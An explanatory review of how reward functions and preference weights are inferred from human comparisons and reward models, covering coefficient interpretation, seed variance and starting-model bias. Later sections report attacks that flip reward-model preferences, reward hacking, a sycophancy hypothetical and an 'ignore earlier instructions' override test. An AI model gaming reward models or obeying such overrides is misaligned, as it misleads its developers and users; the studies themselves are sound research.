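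Comparing short pieces of behaviour can also reveal more about the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparing all possible fragments, down to single steps, determines the reward for every possible step if the form and scale of the noise are known. Comparing only complete sequences from the beginning determines the reward only up to potential shaping. Similarly, comparing complete chatbot responses can't determine how to divide the score among individual words.

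This ambiguity often does no harm if the agent stays in the same environment. Van der Laan and colleagues show that observed behaviour still identifies how much better one policy is than another. But the ambiguity can cause problems when the environment changes. Suppose an action is equally likely to succeed or fail. A reward of 10 for success and −10 for failure averages 0, the same as a reward of 0 for both, so behaviour can't distinguish the two reward functions. If the chance of success rises to 90 per cent, the action's average reward is 8 under the first function and still 0 under the second.

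### Influences that the model leaves out

So far, the model has contained everything that affects people's choices. If it leaves something out, the attributes it does contain can absorb the missing influence. Suppose people actually follow the formula

r = 2h + l + 4q

where q is the number of sources a response cites, but the analyst has recorded only helpfulness and length. If longer responses in the dataset always have one more source for every four extra sentences, the fitted formula will be 2h + 2l. If they always have one source fewer for every two extra sentences, it will be 2h − l. The same people with the same priorities would appear to like length in one dataset and dislike it in the other, and both formulas would predict their choices perfectly.

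Shen and colleagues derive a general version of this result. When the model is wrong, the weights it would learn from unlimited data depend on which pairs people compared. A developer who changes how the responses are produced can therefore change the fitted weights even if the annotators' values stay the same.

An omitted attribute has a milder effect if it is unrelated to the others. It then acts like extra noise, so all the fitted weights shrink towards zero by about the same proportion. If the missing attribute typically shifts the difference between two responses by 2 points, the weights shrink by roughly a third, but the ratios between them hardly change.

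People's choices also depend on things other than the value of the options. In an experiment that Bower and Balzano discuss, people judged which of two legislative districts was more compact. They chose district A over B every time and B over C 67 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time. No fixed set of scores can produce this pattern under Bradley-Terry, because B would have to score higher than C, so A's lead over C would have to be larger than its lead over B. Bower and Balzano suggest that people compare whichever features stand out in a particular pair.

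*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if annotators can have a separate default leaning for every pair of responses, any reward function can explain any set of choice probabilities. For instance, if 73 per cent of annotators choose A, then A may be better by one point with no leaning, or B may be better by one point while annotators lean towards A by two. This assumption is very permissive, and researchers can often rule out some leanings. For example, showing each pair in both orders would reveal whether annotators favour whichever response comes first.

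Similar problems affect rewards inferred from behaviour. Tran, Bui and Mai (*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, 2026) warn that a flexible reward can absorb the effects of observation errors and unavailable options. If a lorry driver never uses a bridge because it is closed to lorries, a model that doesn't include the restriction may learn that the driver dislikes the bridge. It would predict the driver's current routes correctly but fail once the bridge opened to lorries.

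### Differences and trade-off rates

If the model is right and its noise scale is fixed, comparisons determine the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt. If the scale is unknown, they still determine ratios of differences, so they can show whether A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C. These conclusions don't depend on how an analyst defines the attributes or how a network arranges its activations.

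Trade-off rates can also be recovered when the scale is unknown, because dividing one weight by another cancels the scale. In the formula 2h + l, one helpful sentence is worth two sentences of length, however consistently the annotators choose. Economists often express these rates in money. EPFL's *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, a tutorial on modelling travel choices, sets the weight on cost to −1 per Swiss franc. The other weights then show how many francs people would pay for one more unit of each attribute, and the noise scale becomes a parameter to estimate.

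A trade-off rate applies only to a particular choice of attributes and units. If one helpful sentence is worth two sentences of length, and sentences average 20 words, then it is worth 40 words of length, which is the same trade-off in different units. If the analyst replaces length with padding, the same reward function gives a different trade-off, in which one helpful sentence is worth three sentences of padding.

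With limited data, a ratio can be much less certain than either of its weights. Carson (2019) shows that the usual ratio for willingness to pay has no defined standard error, because the true weight on cost could be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the estimated weights are 2 for helpful sentences and 0.1 for length, and the 95 per cent interval for length runs from −0.1 to 0.3. By these estimates, one helpful sentence is worth as much as 20 sentences of length, but the true figure could be 7 or 1,000, or people might prefer shorter responses.

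## Coefficients read from preference data and reward models

Several research teams have fitted weights to people's choices between chatbot responses and interpreted those weights as a description of what people prefer. Others have interpreted the weights inside reward models the same way. Most of these teams tested how well their models predict or choose responses, but few tested whether different weights would do as well.

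### Qualities chosen in advance

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) chose thirteen qualities they expected people to care about, such as helpfulness and readability, and added response length. A language model scored each response from 1 to 10 on each quality. The researchers standardised the scores, subtracted one response's scores from the other's, and used logistic regression to predict which response people had preferred. They used 20,000 examples from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people compared an AI assistant's responses, and 20,000 from SHP, a dataset of Reddit posts and replies.

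They interpreted each coefficient as how important that quality is for predicting human judgements. Helpfulness had a coefficient of 0.246 in HH-RLHF, so if one response is a standard deviation more helpful than another and equal in every other way, the model gives it a 56 per cent chance of being preferred.

Go and colleagues ran the regression once with scores from GPT-3.5 and once with scores from Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model. The table shows some of the coefficients for HH-RLHF. A higher score is always better, so a high score for context means the response took the user's situation into account.

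| Quality | Scored by GPT-3.5 | Scored by Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Attention to context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

Across all fourteen inputs, the rank correlation between the two orders is only about 0.27, although the paper describes them as generally consistent except for a few qualities. Both columns describe the same choices by the same people, so the differences can't reflect what those people valued and must come largely from how the two language models scored the responses. If one model scores a quality badly, the regression can shift that quality's weight to others that carry similar information.

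A quality with a small coefficient can still predict well on its own. Helpfulness ranks ninth in the Flan-T5-XL column, but when Go and colleagues used that helpfulness score alone to pick the best of 16 responses, the pick beat a randomly chosen response 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for all fourteen inputs. The qualities are mostly positively correlated, so the others can substitute for helpfulness in the full model.

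To test their method's robustness, the researchers reworded the scoring instructions and found no significant change in how often the picks won. Models trained on separate halves of the data also gave similar scores. These results are good reasons to trust the scores, but models with different weights can pass both tests.

### Qualities found automatically

Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, had a language model propose the qualities instead. GPT-4o compared each of 1,000 preferred responses from HH-RLHF with five others and suggested features that distinguished it. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers kept the 50 features that most helped another language model reconstruct the responses. The human choices affected this selection only by determining which responses were in the sample. GPT-4 then scored responses on each feature, and the researchers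 fitted a linear preference model adapted from Go and colleagues.

"Includes educational content" had the largest coefficient, 0.283, followed in absolute size by "implies a misunderstanding" at −0.215 and "is structured with clear, distinct sections" at 0.206. Bravansky and colleagues concluded that such coefficients identify the most influential features for assessing a response's quality. If they kept the earlier model's logistic form and standardised scores, a coefficient of 0.283 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the feature raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50 to 57 per cent.

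Their comparison of feature sets weakens this conclusion. The model with 50 features predicted 68.1 per cent of choices correctly, while a model with the 14 inputs from the earlier study, which do not include educational content, predicted 68.9 per cent. A model can therefore predict these choices just as well without giving educational content any weight, although it may get some of the same information from inputs such as detail and factual accuracy.

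The coefficients within the list of 50 may also be hard to separate. Responses with clear sections probably often have "detailed explanations and examples" too, which has a coefficient of 0.197. If so, weight could shift from one feature to the other with little loss of accuracy. Bravansky and colleagues tested accuracy with 5, 14 and 50 features and compared models trained on separate parts of the data, but neither test checks individual coefficients.

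### One regression for each feature

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, studied seven datasets without listing any qualities beforehand. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to re-express these differences using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
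3. Have a language model describe each feature from five pairs in which it is strong, and have another check the description on 300 other pairs.
4. Fit a separate logistic regression for each feature, controlling for the difference in word count.

Each result is a change in a response's predicted chance of winning. On LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots' responses, using headings, lists and bold text raises that chance by 19 percentage points, and refusing the user's request lowers it by 31.

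Separate regressions avoid dividing weight between overlapping features, but each coefficient then includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany the feature, apart from length. To see whether features duplicated each other, Movva and colleagues put the top ten for each of five datasets into joint regressions, and 43 of the 50 had statistically significant coefficients. They then added ten features per dataset from *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a method that summarises preference data as written principles, and 34 remained significant. This shows that many of the features carry information the others don't, though a coefficient can stay significant while changing a lot in size.

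The researchers also retrained the autoencoder with a different random seed and with a different embedding model, and found features with similar descriptions. The number of features depended partly on the autoencoder size they chose. On the Community Alignment dataset, an autoencoder with 32 features produced 24 distinct, well-described ones, and an autoencoder with 128 produced 72. Across the datasets, larger autoencoders did not predict preferences better.

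A large coefficient can be poor evidence of people's values. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the responses had brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. The annotators' choices therefore probably don't reflect indifference to the environment, especially since 75 per cent of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalise the topic everywhere.

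An average coefficient can also hide disagreement. Annotators in the same dataset generally preferred lists to paragraphs, with an average coefficient of −0.37 for paragraphs. But the standard deviation between annotators was 0.42, and an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Signs can also differ between datasets. Flippant jokes have a positive coefficient in Reddit and LMArena but a negative one in HH-RLHF.

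Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, so their stated reasons could be compared with the inferred ones. About 60 per cent of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active for the pair being judged, compared with 33 per cent for four inactive features chosen at random. This suggests that the method often finds qualities people had in mind, but the comparison doesn't test how much weight they gave those qualities.

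The 32 features predict preferences almost as well as a full reward model on LMArena, but much less well on HH-RLHF. The measure is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On LMArena the features reach 0.700 and the reward model reaches 0.716. On HH-RLHF the features reach 0.587 and the reward model reaches 0.789. Most of what makes the HH-RLHF choices predictable is therefore missing from the features, though some of their coefficients may reflect it indirectly.

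### Reward models with several scores

Some reward models predict ratings on several attributes and then combine them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a network with two output layers. One gives an overall score learned from comparisons, and the other predicts ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The researchers took a plain average of the attribute scores instead of fitting weights, and in one version averaged that with the overall score.

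They justify relying on the overall score with a theorem, which assumes that the attribute scores taken together correlate positively with overall preference. Under this and some technical conditions,

average attribute score ≥ c × (overall score) − ε

where c and ε are constants that are not negative. They conclude that a higher overall score guarantees a higher minimum for the average attribute score.

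This guarantee is weaker than it may appear. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, responses with overall scores of 4 and 2 must have attribute averages of at least 1 and 0, respectively. The response with the lower overall score could still have the higher average, and either response could score very low on one attribute.

The assumption applies to the attributes as a group, so one of them could correlate negatively with overall preference. Ayres's simulation of overlapping inputs showed that even an attribute that correlates positively with preference does not necessarily warrant a positive weight.

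In the team's experiments, using the overall score alone worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute scores. The attribute ratings may have improved the shared network during training, as the researchers argue. But the researchers chose the equal weights themselves, so the weights are not evidence that people value the attributes equally.

In other models, the weights change from prompt to prompt. Nadaf examined ArmoRM, which scores 19 attributes and sets their weights based on the prompt, so no attribute has a single weight to report. For analyses that need one direction for the whole model, Nadaf uses the plain average across the 19 attributes.

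### The size of a weight in a sparse autoencoder

Zhang and colleagues published individual weights from their sparse-autoencoder reward model, which they trained on about 80,000 comparisons. A feature labelled "guidance and support" has a weight of 0.000360, and one labelled "risk-taking and consequences", which responds to talk of illegal activity, has a weight of −0.000885.

Comparing these weights requires knowing how strongly and how often each feature is active. A feature adds its weight times its activation to the score, and adds nothing when inactive. The activations and frequencies in this table are invented.

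| | Guidance and support | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.00036 | −0.000885 |
| Activation when active | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of responses where active | 50% | 0.1% |
| Effect on the score when active | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Average effect across all responses | 0.18 | −0.00009 |

With these numbers, the feature with the smaller weight has an average effect about 2,000 times as large as the other feature's. If its activation were 1 instead of 1,000, it would barely affect any choice. The average effect is also an incomplete measure of importance, because a rare feature can matter a great deal if it is active in exactly the responses a developer most wants to prevent.

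A comparison depends on how much the activations differ between the two responses. The feature labelled "calculations and programming" has a weight of 0.000801, among the largest positive weights in the published examples. If someone asks a mathematical question, this feature will probably be active in both responses, so much of its effect will cancel. Such comparisons provide little information about its weight.

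The small size of the weights may also reflect the training setup. The model was trained for three passes through the data in batches of 512, which is about 470 updates, at a learning rate of 0.000004. If the researchers used the Adam optimiser, as they did for the autoencoder, each update would usually move a weight by at most about the learning rate. No weight would then have moved much more than 0.002 from its starting value, however much the annotators cared about the feature.

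The feature labels also need checking. One of the passages that activates the feature labelled "ethical considerations" only invites more questions, so the feature's positive weight might partly reward polite endings. Another passage, about making code easier to reuse, appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

In a smaller version of the model, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of features from 8 to 32 times the size of the network's hidden layer. The overall benchmark score stayed between 62.5 and 63.9 out of 100. Very different dictionaries of features therefore support almost equally good reward models, and a theme that has one weight in a small dictionary may be split among several features in a large one.

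*SparseRM* (2025) uses a similar method to judge whether answers are true. It selects the ten features most closely associated with preferred or rejected answers in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and looks up their existing descriptions. The paper considers four of the ten directly relevant to correctness, including "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling", and concludes that the model has developed internal mechanisms for judging such preferences. The labels make this plausible, but a feature can distinguish true answers from false ones without the model using it to tell them apart.

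### Projection, ablation and Shapley scores

In an ordinary reward model, projection calculates an internal part's contribution to the score by multiplying the part's output by the value head's weights. Nadaf tested whether the parts with the largest contributions are also the ones the score depends on most.

Nadaf ran the test on two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, each with 64 parts, using three pairs of responses per model. For each part, Nadaf replaced its activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one, reran the rest of the network, and recorded the change in the score. The size of a part's contribution did not predict the size of this change. The rank correlation averaged −0.26 in Skywork-Reward and −0.03 in ArmoRM.

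On the helpfulness pair in Skywork-Reward, a part in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the activity of a part in the first layer changed the score by 30.3 points. Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy among the parts. Another reason is that replacing activity in the first layer changes almost all the later computation, while projection counts only what a part adds directly to the final activations. Three pairs are too few to estimate the usual correlation, but they show that the two measures can disagree badly.

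Nadaf also used projection to look for broader preferences. Comparing the network's activations on contrasting texts gave directions for six concepts, and Nadaf measured how closely each aligned with the value head. In Skywork-Reward, all six alignments were positive, including those for confidence (0.26) and hedging (0.25). These alignments are hard to interpret as preferences because confident writing usually hedges less.

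Adding each direction to the network's activations raised the score proportionally, and for all six concepts the rise per unit was between 2.8 and 3 times the alignment. The linear formula gives a constant ratio like this if the direction is added near the value head, so the test may largely repeat the projection rather than confirm a causal effect. On actual responses, the same model gave lower scores to longer, more confident and more sycophantic ones, though Nadaf tested only two or three pairs for each quality.

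Ablation, which removes a part or an input and measures the change, comes closer to what people usually mean by dependence, but it can miss inputs that substitute for each other. Suppose a reward model gives 4 points to any response that contains either a quotation or a link, and a response has both. Removing just one of them leaves the score unchanged, so ablating them one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

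Shapley scores handle this case better. They use a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings. The analyst adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each raises the score, and averages over every possible order. The quotation adds 4 points if it comes before the link and nothing if it comes after, so it gets 2 points, and so does the link. The Shapley scores always add up to the total, but ablation effects may not.

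With 64 parts there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, so analysts have to rely on samples or shortcuts. They must also decide what replaces a missing input. If they use its average value, they may create unrealistic responses. If they predict it from the other inputs, an input the model ignores can get credit because it correlates with one the model uses.

For a linear model, if missing inputs take their average values, the Shapley score of an input is

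weight × (its value − its average value)

Changing the input's units therefore makes no difference, which solves one of the problems with tiny weights. But the scores still depend on how the analyst describes the response. For example, suppose the reward is 2 points per helpful sentence plus 1 point per sentence of length. If the average response has three helpful sentences and five of padding, a response with four helpful sentences and six of padding earns a reward 4 points above average. If the analyst describes responses by helpfulness and length, each gets credit for 2 of those points. If the analyst uses helpfulness and padding instead, helpfulness gets 3 points and padding gets 1.

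### Published claims with support beyond one model

Despite these problems, coefficients can be very useful for finding preferences that a developer doesn't want. For this, the sign only has to be right and the effect large enough to matter. The developer can then read the examples behind the coefficient, as Movva and colleagues did for sustainability.

Their finding about refusals on LMArena has the strongest support. Reading the examples confirmed that the feature picks out pairs in which one response correctly refuses a harmful request and the other often complies. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent, with no clear loss elsewhere. This supports the claim that training on these votes makes reward models score unsafe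 answers higher. It doesn't show that users dislike every kind of refusal, or that the effect is exactly 31 points.

Some other coefficients also have the same sign across methods. Detail has a positive coefficient in HH-RLHF whether the scores come from GPT-3.5 or Flan-T5-XL, and again among the 50 automatic features. The coefficient of 0.206 for clear sections fits Movva and colleagues' finding that people prefer structured formatting in several datasets. In the Reddit data, Bravansky and colleagues found a positive coefficient for a playful tone, and Movva and colleagues found that informal language raises a response's chance of winning by 7 points. The studies share some of their data, so the agreement is more between methods than between separate groups of people. It supports the directions of these preferences but not their sizes or order.

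Some evidence also supports the direction of the weights in the sparse-autoencoder reward model. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety-related feature, the scores of safe responses to safety questions rose, while other scores hardly changed. This fits their claim that the feature helps the model reward safe behaviour, but it isn't evidence that a feature with a weight of 0.0008 matters twice as much as one with a weight of 0.0004.

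In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question lowers a response's chance of winning by 14 points. They warn that a model trained on these choices may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, and they cite earlier work that found training on this dataset increases overconfidence. This negative coefficient gives developers good reason to test for overconfidence before using the data, even if the true effect is 8 or 20 points rather than 14.

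## Retraining and altering reward models

The coefficients of a single reward model can reflect the preference data, chance events during training, or the language model that the developer started from. Researchers can separate these influences by keeping the data fixed and changing one of the other two. They can also change the responses that a finished reward model scores.

### Ten value heads on one network

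Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, tested how much a response's score depends on the training run. They began training a reward model based on Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google language model. Partway through, they froze the network, added nine value heads to the original, and trained all ten on the same comparisons. Each head had its own 2,048 weights but read the same activations.

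The heads gave the same response quite different scores. For each preferred response in four sets of test pairs, the researchers calculated the variance of the ten scores. The variances ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4 in every set. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of two points, and a response that leads another by two points would normally have an 88 per cent chance of being preferred.

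These figures exaggerate the disagreement because they include constant offsets between the heads, which don't affect preferences. Banerjee and colleagues also subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred one's, which removes the offsets. The ten differences still varied substantially, so offsets can't explain all of the disagreement.

However, subtraction doesn't remove differences in scale. Suppose all ten heads rank the responses identically, but their scales vary with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. If one response leads another by five points on average, the variance of that lead will be 1, even though every head ranks the same response higher. Fully trained heads should end up with the same scale, since they are fitted to the same choices with the same assumed level of noise, but these heads were trained for only half a pass through the data. Banerjee and colleagues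 conclude that the heads learned meaningfully different preferences, but they don't report how often the heads ranked a pair of responses differently, which would be the best evidence for this.

Some of the disagreement may come from the heads' starting weights rather than from training. The heads received 2,060 updates at a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and fell towards zero, which means few weights can have moved by much more than 0.01. Standard random initialization for a layer of this size draws weights between about −0.022 and 0.022. If the nine added heads were initialized this way, their final weights still depended heavily on their starting values.

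The experiment also leaves out any disagreement that comes from retraining the whole network. All ten heads used activations from one network, which had already learned from the comparisons. Retraining that network could change what the activations record, so fully retrained reward models might disagree more or less than these heads did.

### Five seeds and a steady average

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, retrained a larger reward model five times on the same data with different random seeds. A seed is a number that sets the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They also trained it five times with the same seed, to see how much variation came from hardware and rounding. The table gives the standard deviations, in percentage points, of the scores on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

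| Part of the test | Five different seeds | One seed, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Focus | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Safety | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Ties | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Average of all six | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The average is steady mainly because changes in the six scores partly cancel out. If the scores varied independently, their mean would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, not far from the 1.1 observed. A developer who looked only at the average would miss the much larger changes in Ties, which tests how a model handles answers of similar quality. When two answers are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can reverse their order.

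Repeating a run with the same seed can give false confidence. In five runs with one fixed seed, the reward model's safety score rose 54.6 points above the starting model's, and the runs barely differed. Across five different seeds, the average gain in safety was only 45.3 points. The overall gains were almost the same, at 29.2 and 29.8 points. The fixed seed had apparently produced a reward model that was unusually good at safety and worse at something else.

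Even with these results, reward models may disagree widely about individual responses. Two models that each judge 90 per cent of pairs correctly may make the same mistakes, or they may disagree on as many as 20 per cent of the pairs.

Melikidze and colleagues also use a group of value heads to decide which responses to compare next, and they handle offsets more carefully than Banerjee and colleagues. They penalise each head if its two scores for a pair don't add up to about zero, which stops the heads drifting apart by a constant. This doesn't fix the scale, because a head can still double the gap between the two scores without penalty. A second penalty, which fades over time, keeps each head near its random starting weights so that the heads don't all become alike. How much the heads disagree therefore depends partly on how strong the developers make that second penalty.

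### The starting model

Reward models retrained with a different seed still start from the same language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

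Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they also favoured communion in their top ten, but by less.

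The researchers also asked about the worst thing ever, which tests whether the models were responding to the question. A model that gave the word "freedom" a high score regardless of the question would do so here too. For agency and communion, the difference between the two families reversed, as it should if it concerns values. But for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, it kept the same direction, so those differences may reflect how highly each family scores certain words, whatever the question.

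To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues looked at the language models themselves. For each possible answer, they compared its probability p under Gemma with its probability q under Llama, using the score

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps very unlikely answers from dominating. An answer with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 under the two models scores 0.32. A meaningless fragment with a probability of one in a million under Llama scores about 0.000003, even though it is a thousand times more likely under Llama than under the other model. When two small models were compared on about 85,500 answers, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of various sizes.

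Existing reward models also differ in their developers and training data, so the researchers trained their own. They used the same settings for both families and repeated the experiment with two non-overlapping preference datasets. The difference between the families appeared again and persisted when they varied the source and amount of data.

The values found in one of these reward models could therefore be those of its starting model, Llama or Gemma, rather than those of its annotators. One likely reason is that comparisons of full-length responses provide little information about how to score a single word, so training leaves much of the starting model's behaviour in place. It is less clear how much the starting model affects scores for ordinary responses, where the comparisons provide more guidance.

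### Why observed choices can mislead

Retraining can show that a preference is stable, but not which quality of a response causes it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a problem of causal inference. They compare the prompt and the two responses to a medical treatment, and the person's choice to its outcome. To predict from past choices what would happen if a response had different features, an analyst has to assume, among other things, that:

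- the chosen features capture everything in the text that affects people's choices
- no characteristic of the people choosing affects both what they see and what they prefer
- every combination of features can occur in the data.

The last assumption fails when features always occur together. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, questions about work tend to get formal answers. If every work question gets a formal answer, the data can't show whether people would like an informal one.

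The second assumption can fail when people write their own prompts. For example, medical experts may ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Suppose that experts write 90 per cent of the specialised questions and prefer the technical answer 80 per cent of the time, while other users prefer it 30 per cent of the time. Technical answers to these questions will then be chosen 75 per cent of the time. If the developer gave the same questions to a random group of users, 20 per cent of them experts, technical answers would be chosen only 40 per cent of the time. Random assignment removes the link between who people are and which prompts they judge, although their preferences will still differ.

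The effect of a feature can also depend on the prompt. People may want a summary to be more concise than a story, so shortening the answer can improve a summary but make a story worse. A single weight on conciseness would mix the two effects, in proportions that depend on how many prompts of each kind the dataset contains.

### Preferences that flip under rewording

Changing the text directly avoids many of these problems because the researcher decides what varies. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests whether changes that should not matter can reverse a reward model's choice between two responses. It starts with pairs that the model ranks correctly and alters both responses in one of two ways.

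To reword a response, the researchers find the five words or word fragments where a small change would most affect the score, and have GPT-4o rewrite the text at those points without changing its meaning. They repeat this up to fifteen times, stopping once the preference flips. The other method adds a one-sentence warning, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", to the better response and a one-sentence endorsement to the worse one. The researchers try up to five such combinations.

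The table gives results for three reward models on pairs that test harmlessness. It shows flips as a percentage of the pairs that each model initially judged correctly.

| Reward model | Correct before the change | Flipped by rewording | Flipped by added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, based on Llama | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3 | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

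These figures show that a determined search can reverse many preferences, but not how often ordinary rewording would. A search that targets the most sensitive words and stops at the first flip will find the weakest point in each judgment. Many flips may also involve pairs with nearly equal scores. The researchers count only changes from right to wrong, while ordinary rewording would also turn some wrong judgments into right ones.

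The changes may also affect the quality of a response. In one example, a response that begins "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down" becomes "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". The advice is much the same, but the tone is different, which matters when someone is talking about their drinking. A reader might also reasonably think less of an answer that warns it may be harmful. A fairer test would ask people to judge the altered pairs as well.

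The results on TruthfulQA point to a different problem, which is low accuracy before any change. The Skywork model based on Llama preferred the answer labelled correct in only 28 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Rewording flipped 63 per cent of these correct preferences, but that rate describes fewer than a third of all pairs. Some labels may be at fault, because the researchers marked an answer as wrong if its wording wasn't similar enough to a reference answer.

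The paper attributes the flips to "unstable features" found using a sparse autoencoder. A classifier using these features was 94 per cent accurate at distinguishing pairs with added sentences from the originals. Accuracy fell to 83 per cent when the researchers reworded the warnings and endorsements. The classifier had therefore partly learned to recognise particular phrases, although most of its accuracy carried over to the new wording.

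### Optimising against reward models that score alike

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on pairs of responses, but they use them to train chatbots. Under the usual training objective, the best possible chatbot follows a formula that Christian and colleagues also use:

new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(k × reward)

A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the constant k larger. Constant offsets cancel out, but the sizes of reward differences matter, as do the scores of responses that a test may never include.

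Suppose that k is 1 and two reward models score every reply 0, except that the second gives 10 to one kind of flattering reply. The starting chatbot gives this kind of reply once in a thousand times. A test made from its ordinary responses would contain very few of these replies, so the two models would have almost the same accuracy. Yet a chatbot fully optimised against the second model would give the flattering reply 96 per cent of the time.

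Two reward models with perfect accuracy can have different effects. Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to give a good and a bad response. If the reward model scores the good response 0.1 points higher, optimisation raises that response's probability only to 52 per cent, whereas a 3-point lead raises it to 95 per cent. Accuracy is the same in both cases because it depends only on which response scored higher.

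In early experiments, Melikidze and colleagues used scores from one of the Skywork reward models to label preference data. The reward model outperformed the language model they were using as a judge on RewardBench 2, but the chatbots trained on its labels became significantly worse.

They also compared several ways of choosing which responses to pair. For each resulting dataset, they trained a reward model and, separately, a chatbot. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

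| How the pairs were chosen | Reward model on RewardBench 2 | Chatbot, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain comparison | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Original dataset's pairs | 29.5 | 3.7 |
| Probable best against probable worst | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| Large model against small model | 10.0 | 13.7 |

The researchers treat differences of less than 2 points on RewardBench 2 as noise, so the first three datasets produced equally good reward models. Chatbots trained on those datasets improved by very different amounts, and the dataset with the worst reward model produced the best chatbot. This shows that a reward model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how much a chatbot will improve when trained on the same data. The experiment isn't a direct test of optimisation against equally accurate reward models, because the chatbots learned directly from the comparisons, not from the reward models.

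Developers often respond to uncertainty by averaging several reward models. This can remove only the errors that the models don't share. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, whose title states that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", which means earning high scores without giving good responses. Heads that share a frozen network are likely to share many errors. The results on Llama and Gemma suggest that a developer should also average over different starting models.

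Banerjee and colleagues went further by discouraging the chatbot from changing its behaviour where the ten heads disagreed. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, 80 times with this method and 80 times with the standard one, and used a larger reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. Under the standard method, 29 per cent of the trained models did worse than GPT-2 had done before training, compared with 5 per cent under the new method. Average quality was about the same for both methods.

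Part of this improvement may come from a stronger overall penalty for change. The new method multiplies that penalty by the variance of the ten raw scores, which was usually well above 1, so the penalty would be stronger almost everywhere. Offsets between the heads also inflate that variance. Comparing the two methods at the same average penalty would show whether it helps to know where the heads disagree. Training a separate chatbot against each head would test more directly how much the choice among similar reward models matters.

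### Similar averages and different behaviour

Average scores can also hide differences in behaviour between language models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the seed for a model's initial training lowered the correlation between two models' refusal patterns from 0.984 to 0.811.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of training history rather than chance. They trained language models on survey questions on which most Democrats disagree with most Republicans, and varied the mix of the two parties' answers at each stage. They then measured how evenly each model's answers were split between the parties.

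Models that ended up equally balanced could differ greatly in how easily an instruction changed their answers. The researchers told each model to ignore its earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. With two stages of training, this changed 58 per cent of the relevant answers in models that had been balanced after both stages, but only 7 per cent in those that had leaned Republican after the first stage and 5 per cent in those that had leaned Democratic. With three stages, the corresponding figures were 38, 1 and 4 per cent.

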